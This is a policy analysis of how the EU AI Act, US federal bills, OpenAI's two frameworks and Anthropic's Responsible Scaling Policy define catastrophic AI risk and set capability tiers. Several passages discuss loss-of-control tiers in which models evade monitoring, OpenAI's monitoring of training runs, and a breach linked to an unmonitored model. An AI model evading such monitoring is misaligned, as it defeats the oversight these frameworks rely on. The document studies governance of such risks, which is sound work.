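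The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show compliance with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

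The Code's chapter on safety and security leaves developers to set their own thresholds, whereas California's legislature specified figures. The developer first identifies its model's systemic risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from each, in numbers or words. For each risk it then sets measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Finally, it states and justifies the conditions under which it would accept the risk, with a safety margin in case its tests have missed something.

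These acceptance criteria have more force than anything in SB 53. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable by its own criteria must not continue development, release or use until it has reduced the risk. The Commission's AI Office can also question the criteria.

Even so, the Code leaves a lot to the developer. One company might treat the biological risk as unacceptable once a model gives a novice a 1 percent chance of making a dangerous pathogen, while another might wait until the chance is 10 percent. Each could justify its choice with expert opinion and a safety margin, and the Code sets no number that would show the second company to be wrong. A statutory figure would not settle the dispute either, because both companies are considering an attack that could kill far more than 50 people. They disagree about what likelihood is acceptable, which the American laws leave just as open by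 using the word "foreseeable".

Once harm has occurred, the EU's act counts the death of one person, or serious harm to one person's health, as a serious incident. The Code gives signatories two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health. California requires a report for a single injury only in certain cases.

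### Federal proposals

At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). President Trump's administration had spent the previous year trying to weaken state laws by other means.

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws are "onerous", a test of the burden on companies rather than the harm a law guards against. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules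 override some conflicting state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That seems right about the order, but states can change their laws under pressure that has no legal force. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it.

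Congress had several proposals to consider. They differ most in what would justify stopping a model.

| Proposal (2026) | What would justify action | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit the model |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Superintelligence itself | A permanent ban |
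| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damages | A federal judge could suspend the model |
| Amodei's principles, November | "Unacceptable risk", or capabilities that outrun safeguards | The government could block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's proposed standards, November | A model about to pass a set level of capability | The developer would have to show adequate safeguards, with enforcement left open |

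In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which required large developers to publish a framework on "catastrophic risk" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft's safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk opens with the same words as California's (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*). PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *FRONTIER Act*, gives the thresholds as more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

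Under the bill, federal officials could use these figures to justify emergency orders against a model, which the state laws do not allow. Rep. Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), says the orders would apply to models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have prohibited some releases in advance. The FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model until an official intervened, and the official would have to show that the danger was imminent as well as grave.

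Anthropic's draft bill is similar but narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October, the risk would have to stem from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The need for a judge's order may be one reason he considers it weaker.

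Both bills would stop other parts of the federal government from suspending models on these grounds. Anthropic has a particular interest in this because in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Besides protecting the public from Anthropic's models, a precise threshold and a single route to suspension would protect the company from another such order.

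On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a pace of development tied to safety. The power to block a model would cover training and internal use as well as release. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative blog, summarises the test as "unacceptable risk". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a further trigger, which is met when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

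This kind of test can apply earlier than a casualty threshold. A government could stop a training run because a developer's security had fallen behind, without having to predict an attack. The test also gives officials more discretion, and a company that objected to an order would find it harder to prove that its risk was acceptable than to prove that fewer than 51 people were in danger. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's earlier proposal in June also named areas to test, including cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control.

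OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It had already asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules based on capability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. The post contains no casualty or dollar figures.

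OpenAI favours setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. For the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor what the model is doing. A second report by InfoCom says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores also have no fixed relation to harm, since a model could predict text better than its predecessor without being any better at helping someone build a weapon.

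Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject thresholds of this sort. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Casar answers, in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that people must not build AI too powerful for them to control, a standard that does not depend on how many casualties a model might cause.

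### Whether a federal law would displace the states' definitions

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call, Trahan faced significant pushback over that provision. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the Act would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

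This would change the severity thresholds little, because the bill uses the same figures, but states could no longer choose different ones. If Illinois wanted to lower the threshold to 20 casualties after a near miss, it would have to persuade Congress to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, raised the same worry about speed when he told the Washington conference that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

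On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor" that would leave more protective state laws in force. Amodei took a similar position eleven days later, although Anthropic's October draft would have overridden certain state laws, including California's. Industry groups and their allies want a single rule. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's response to a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that a federal law will help only if it unifies the rules and pre-empts the states.

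*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. This improves the prospects of a federal floor, which would leave more protective state laws in place. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might define catastrophe as 20 casualties but require only a published framework, while the federal law set the threshold at 50 and also required audits. The state's definition would be stricter but its duties weaker, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether the state law survived.

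## OpenAI: two documents with two definitions

OpenAI first published a definition of catastrophic AI risk in December 2023, 21 months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. It now has two definitions. One is in the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. The other, with much lower figures, is in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet California and European Union requirements. Both documents set almost the same levels of model ability at which OpenAI acts, but only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, contains OpenAI's strongest promise, to halt development.

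### From "many individuals" to thousands

OpenAI's beta version of the Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, covered "catastrophic risk". A footnote defined this as any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and explicitly included existential risk. In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI changed the term to "severe harm", replaced "many individuals" with "thousands of people", kept the dollar figure and dropped the reference to existential risk.

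This probably did not raise the threshold. The beta put "many" beside hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is more than almost any natural disaster has cost, so OpenAI probably already meant thousands of people. But fifty people are many in ordinary speech, so someone could have read the beta as covering a chemical attack that killed fifty people at a railway station. On that reading, the threshold rose.

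The death and dollar thresholds in the current definition are still badly matched. When the US Department of Transportation weighs a safety rule against its cost, it values each death prevented at about $13 million. At that value, 2,000 deaths come to $26 billion. The least that "hundreds of billions" can mean is $200 billion, roughly eight times as much. A purely financial disaster must therefore be far worse than a lethal one to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. California's two thresholds are much closer, since 51 deaths come to about $660 million and the dollar threshold is $1 billion.

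OpenAI says it set the bar high because the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size. That justifies a high figure, but it doesn't explain why the figure is thousands rather than hundreds.

Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI changed its capability thresholds much more than its severity threshold. Under the beta, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI rates what the model can do and separately assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Only two levels remain, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could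 introduce unprecedented pathways. The levels therefore differ in whether the pathways are new, and neither has its own threshold for deaths.

The 2025 version lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the beta, a model reached Critical if it could find and exploit unknown security holes "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", meaning important systems with strong defences.

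For biological weapons, OpenAI loosened its thresholds instead. In the beta, a model was Critical if it could enable anyone to make a known biological threat. The 2025 version has no such entry under Critical, and covers help for novices with a basic technical background under High. The beta also rated a model High if it helped an expert develop any novel threat, whereas the current text mentions only "highly dangerous" novel threats, and only under Critical. OpenAI thus tightened one set of thresholds and loosened another while the dollar figure stayed the same. It seems to have judged each field separately rather than deriving the thresholds from a figure for harm.

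The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compares the two versions and praises the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. It raises concerns about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and objects that OpenAI never says how sure it must be that its safeguards work. This is a good objection, because "sufficiently minimize" could mean cutting the chance of a catastrophe to one in a thousand or one in a million, and the framework doesn't specify which.

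### Severity as one of five criteria

OpenAI does not track every capability that could lead to thousands of deaths. To become a Tracked Category, with High and Critical levels and tests before each covered release, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI says it based partly on Meta's safety framework:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
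- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale of the footnote.
- **Net new:** nobody could already bring about the outcome at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

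Severity alone does not determine which capabilities OpenAI tracks. A nuclear attack would exceed any threshold of harm that a company or legislature has proposed, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its Tracked Categories to its Research Categories, which have no High or Critical levels. The main obstacle to tracking them was measurement. OpenAI explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

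AI self-improvement, the ability of a model to speed up AI research, is the opposite case. OpenAI tracks it without saying how many people it might harm. OpenAI's concern is that research could speed up so much that its oversight misses new dangers, with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". If the consequences are hard to predict, OpenAI can't have worked out that they exceed a few thousand deaths. Tracking the capability is still sensible, because a model that speeds up research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. But the decision rests on a general argument about losing control, and hardly at all on the footnote's figures.

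OpenAI gives a number of deaths in only one entry of its table of tracked capabilities. Under Critical for biology, it writes that spreading the ability to create a highly lethal and transmissible new agent could cause "millions of deaths". The cybersecurity entries refer to "catastrophe" and to a shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI does not explain in the table how automated hacking would lead to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

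### A second framework for regulators

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. SB 53 had required large developers to have a published framework since 1 January, so OpenAI must have relied on another document for almost five months, presumably the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

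The Preparedness Framework was an awkward fit for the statute because it addressed only harm to thousands of people, which seems to leave out everything between that level and California's threshold of more than 50. OpenAI could have replied that its High level for biological and chemical weapons would also cover many smaller attacks, but its own definition would have weighed against that argument.

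In the new document, OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". It explains that the framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's evolving practices, and that it does not depend on the laws' compute thresholds. OpenAI does not mention how much the casualty figures differ.

There is a decent argument for keeping the documents separate. If every promise in a company's research framework were enforceable, its lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and staff would hesitate to try new methods. But the separation means that California can no longer penalise a broken promise in the Preparedness Framework as a breach of OpenAI's frontier AI framework. SB 53's rule against false statements could still apply, since a claim that OpenAI had followed the Preparedness Framework would usually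 also be a claim about how it manages catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would then have to show that OpenAI had materially misled people, and reasonable statements made in good faith would be exempt.

### Whether the seriously injured count

The Frontier Governance Framework's definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities". SB 53 also counts serious injuries toward its threshold. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed fewer than 20 people, seriously injured about 50 and sent thousands to hospital, most of them with milder symptoms. A similar attack with a frontier model's expert help would probably meet the statute's threshold, but it would fall well short of the framework's 50 fatalities and of the thousands of people killed or gravely injured in OpenAI's other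 definition.

OpenAI may have omitted "serious injury" because it summarised the statute carelessly. The omission was avoidable. The law firm Skadden's briefing, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), includes "serious injury" in its one-sentence summary of the definition, although it omits the single-incident condition, which OpenAI keeps.

The gap is probably harmless legally, since a developer cannot reduce its duties under a statute by paraphrasing it. OpenAI also states in its introduction that the framework covers catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA" (SB 53), and that "systemic" risk in the document always includes these. The word "including" before the figure of 50 fatalities also makes that figure an example of severe harm rather than the limit. If the Attorney General complained that OpenAI had ignored an attack likely to injure 60 people,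 the company would struggle to defend itself with the narrower figure, because the same document adopts the statutory definition two pages earlier.

The wording could still matter inside the company. An engineer checking whether a scenario is in scope will probably turn to the page with the numbers, and that page mentions only deaths. Adding "or serious injuries" would remove the problem.

In other respects OpenAI's text is broader than California's. It refers to "property damages or losses", which might include lost sales, and it omits the statute's exclusion of falls in share value. Its cyber category covers models that help human attackers, whereas SB 53's list includes only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Its weapons category covers accidents as well as attacks.

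### The same levels at a lower figure

The two documents show little sign that OpenAI made its capability thresholds more sensitive when it lowered the severity threshold from thousands of people to 50. It should have done so if the severity threshold determined the capability thresholds.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses |
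| Lowest level | None | Tier 1: little more than public sources offer, or modest technical help |
| Cyber, middle level | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Tier 2: the same, as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| Cyber, top level | Critical: finds and exploits unknown holes in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | Tier 3: the same |
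| Biology, middle level | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Tier 2: the same |
| Biology, top level | Critical: enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new one without human intervention | Tier 3: the same |
| Result of reaching the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None specific to the tier |

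The only new phrase in the upper tiers, about small organisations, if anything makes the threshold slightly harder to reach. A model that helped only a large criminal group or a government to scale up its attacks could be High under the Preparedness Framework without clearly meeting Tier 2. With a lower severity figure, the new wording should have made the threshold easier to reach.

Tier 1 is new, but reaching it triggers no safeguards. The beta version had low and medium levels, which OpenAI deleted in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. OpenAI probably brought back a lower tier because the EU's Code of Practice calls for a series of measurable tiers.

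This is a weak spot, because Tier 1 for cybersecurity includes a model that gives "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods of attack. Known methods can do great damage. The 2017 NotPetya attack spread partly through a vulnerability that Microsoft had already patched, and it is commonly estimated to have cost companies around $10 billion. Much of that was lost business, which SB 53 does not count, but the attack also wiped a huge number of computers. If the threshold is a billion dollars, a team setting the tiers should at least have asked whether help with such an attack belonged in Tier 2, though it could reasonably have set the question aside if the threshold were hundreds of billions.

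In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent thousands of deaths, since an epidemic could kill that many people but few chemical attacks could. The reasoning is much weaker at a threshold of 50 casualties, because a chemical attack in a crowded building could easily injure that many. The Frontier Governance Framework nonetheless gives biological tests the same priority, for the same reason.

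OpenAI could defend the overlap by arguing that its existing thresholds were already sensitive enough. A novice with a known chemical agent is more likely to injure dozens of people than thousands, so the High level arguably fits California's figure better than OpenAI's own. That may be true for biology and chemistry. If so, the voluntary framework was stricter than its definition required, and OpenAI never based the High level on its figure of thousands.

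### What OpenAI promises at the top level

The documents differ much more in what happens when a model reaches the top level. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three tracked capabilities, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Fortune (2026) described this in August as a commitment to pause development while OpenAI worked out further protections.

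The Frontier Governance Framework contains no such instruction for Tier 3. OpenAI says that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection, and that a model within those levels may go on to further development and internal use. OpenAI does not say that development must stop if the risk is too high, though a reader might infer it.

If OpenAI found a model to be Critical for biology and kept training it for a month before deciding what safeguards the model needed, it would break the Preparedness Framework. California would find it harder to show a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework, because OpenAI could say that it had not deployed the model and had judged the remaining risk acceptable. EU rules might fill part of this gap. Signatories of the Code of Practice must stop development when a risk is unacceptable by their own criteria,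 and OpenAI describes its public document as only a summary of the fuller framework it keeps for that purpose.

The voluntary promise has weaknesses too. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards, and OpenAI alone decides whether they are good enough. The framework also lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause.

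The two frameworks also apply to different models. The Preparedness Framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance capabilities, and OpenAI can choose a checkpoint during training at which to apply it. The Frontier Governance Framework limits its assessments to models deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight. A dangerous model still in training could therefore fall mostly under the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

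### What the laws added

The Frontier Governance Framework covers two kinds of risk that are not among OpenAI's three tracked capabilities. One is harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI once had levels for this risk in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, where a model was High for persuasion if its content could match the effect of a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

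The 2026 document covers manipulation again but does not bring back the risk levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor after release. That makes sense for influence campaigns, whose effects depend on who runs them and how many accounts they have. But the EU's Code calls for measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including manipulation. OpenAI may have such tiers in its unpublished framework, although it says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation.

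The legal document's other addition is loss of control. OpenAI's definition borrows SB 53's wording on models that evade control and on autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. At Tier 2, a model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out evasion. OpenAI warns that these tiers may change substantially. The voluntary Preparedness Framework lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards and replicating without human help, only as Research Categories, without levels.

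The Preparedness Framework is more exact about self-improvement. A model is Critical if, for example, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI did not reuse this measure in its loss-of-control tiers. A model that sped up research this much but was easy to monitor could therefore be Critical under the Preparedness Framework but below Tier 3 in the other document.

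The Frontier Governance Framework lists nuclear and radiological weapons because SB 53 names both, but its tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation about classified information and fissile material, and promises more research. The laws' lists of dangers clearly affected which subjects OpenAI wrote about. The laws' casualty and dollar figures appear in the definition but have no visible effect on any of the tiers.

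### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the framework's 2025 wording.

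Eleven days later OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That description understates the 2025 revision, which introduced the five criteria and replaced the old system of scores. But the Critical levels for biology and cybersecurity still resemble the beta's, and the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars does date back to 2023.

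OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses the milder word "evolve". It says the new framework will combine monitoring, alignment and security across training as well as deployment. The post gives no death toll or dollar figure and does not suggest that the definition of severe harm needs to change.

The Hugging Face breach helps explain this emphasis. According to Constantin's report of a briefing by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model responsible because the company had underestimated what it could do. As far as anyone has reported, the breach killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI needed better controls on models in training, whatever harm it expected from them after release, and a lower severity threshold would not have prevented the breach.

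Some of the new controls don't depend on the framework's levels. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it rated High for cybersecurity. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity, and OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rule based on an existing model's ability is easier to apply than one based on severe harm, because staff can compare test scores without first agreeing on how a disaster might happen.

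OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by the start of December 2026, so the April 2025 figures still stand. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and said that the model's safeguards reduced the risk of "severe harm" enough for release. It thus applied the Critical level before making the update it had planned to make first. This did not break a commitment, because OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to make the update by then. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

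Meanwhile, OpenAI has been changing its practice without waiting for the new text. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company also now believes that frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases could make the severity threshold matter more, because arguing that a model is safe enough requires saying how much harm would be too much. However, OpenAI could also write a safety case that addresses only whether the model can escape its sandbox.

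OpenAI's public proposals point toward measuring capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own models' scores to support its November proposal for limits based on perplexity. The scores come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

If the rewritten Preparedness Framework replaces the High and Critical levels, OpenAI will have to decide whether to copy the changes into its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it has promised to keep up to date with its policies. It must publish any material update to that document within 30 days, with a justification. It has made no such promise about the Preparedness Framework, so the first dated explanation of new thresholds could appear in the Frontier Governance Framework.

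## Anthropic: from figures to plain meaning

Anthropic put figures on AI catastrophe three months before OpenAI did. It later removed them from its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it does not use SB 53's definition. The scale of possible harm still matters in the policy, mainly through the wording of individual capability thresholds, one of which refers to COVID-19.

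### The figures of 2023

In the first version of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, and warned in a footnote that some catastrophes could be significantly worse. OpenAI's current definition has the same two magnitudes but also counts grave injuries.

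Read literally, the causal test excludes an attack in which a terrorist follows a model's instructions and releases a pathogen, because the terrorist directly causes the deaths and the model only helps. Anthropic can't have meant to exclude such attacks, because in the same document it names misuse as a source of catastrophic risk and gives the example of models that help individuals create biological or cyber threats. In the footnote, Anthropic says it wanted to leave out "broader societal processes" in which AI plays an indirect role, which would presumably include mass unemployment. SB 53's requirement that a model "materially contribute" to the harm fits the terrorist example much better.

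Anthropic used "catastrophe" as a defined term throughout this version, so the figures in the definition affected its other provisions. It set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, its model at the time, was ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind, and not to deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough testing found no risk of catastrophe.

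A model could also reach ASL-3 by passing half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic did not tie that trigger to any number of deaths.

### An undefined word

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, no longer contains the figures. It still commits Anthropic not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The glossary explains terms as basic as "evaluations" but has no entry for "catastrophic". The changelog does not mention the deletion. Anthropic almost certainly dropped the figures in October 2024, when it reworked the policy as version 2.0, since it describes only small changes in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

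Without a definition, readers had to infer what Anthropic was worried about from its capability thresholds. The lower of the two weapons thresholds in version 2.2 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had no minimum death toll, so a crude chemical device that could kill a dozen people would count. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards and treated the list as sensitive.

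Anthropic had therefore moved part of its judgement about severity from a published figure to an unpublished list. It had a good reason to keep the list private, since the list could guide an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to a figure for deaths.

### The footnote of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, introduced a new definition of "catastrophic risk". In a footnote, Anthropic writes that the term refers generally to "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic says it uses the term "in its plain meaning" and does not adopt any statutory definition. It addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The footnote is unchanged in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*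 (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest.

"Plain meaning" is an odd description of this definition. In ordinary speech, a dam failure that drowns two hundred people is a catastrophe. Anthropic's two examples are vastly worse, so they raise the threshold well above ordinary usage, although the words "generally" and "such as" allow for something less extreme. A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would have met the 2023 definition if it passed the causal test, but it's unclear whether it would meet the definition in the 2026 footnote.

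Courts eventually decide what undefined words in a statute mean. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, decides how to interpret it. An outsider who thought Anthropic had ignored a catastrophic risk would have no numerical threshold to cite.

The timing suggests that Anthropic added the footnote to distinguish its use of "catastrophic risk" from the definition in California's SB 53. The law came into force on 1 January 2026, and for almost eight weeks the policy used the term without defining it. A reader could have taken Anthropic's promises about catastrophic risk to cover everything in the statutory definition, a reading the footnote now rules out. Like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though, the policy probably still falls under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

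Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal from June 2026, recommends defining "Catastrophic Risk" in line with SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026). The definition would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also meet a financial test. Anthropic thus wants California's figures in rules for the whole industry but no figures in its own policy. This is consistent if a law has to give courts something to apply and a voluntary policy is mainly meant to direct a company's attention, but without figures the policy is harder to check than the law.

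### Severity inside the thresholds

Anthropic's first two weapons thresholds in 2026 both include a condition about how bad the harm could be, which the 2025 versions lacked.

| Version | Meaning of "catastrophic" | Threshold for known weapons | Threshold for novel weapons or expert teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples | Substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse | No separate threshold |
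| 2.2, May 2025 | Undefined | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats | Significantly helps the same people with chemical or biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Significantly helps capable teams with weapons that could do damage far beyond COVID-19 |
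| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | Replaces scarce experts in developing weapons that could be comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

The condition on known weapons is hard to reconcile with the footnote's definition of "catastrophic". Almost no chemical weapon could threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems, so that definition would exclude nearly all of them from the threshold. Anthropic is presumably using "catastrophic" more loosely here, perhaps in roughly its 2023 sense.

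The new condition has probably changed little in practice so far. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for this threshold. These include security controls and classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous exchanges. But a developer starting afresh could use the condition to decide that a simple nerve agent fell below the threshold.

### The COVID-19 benchmark

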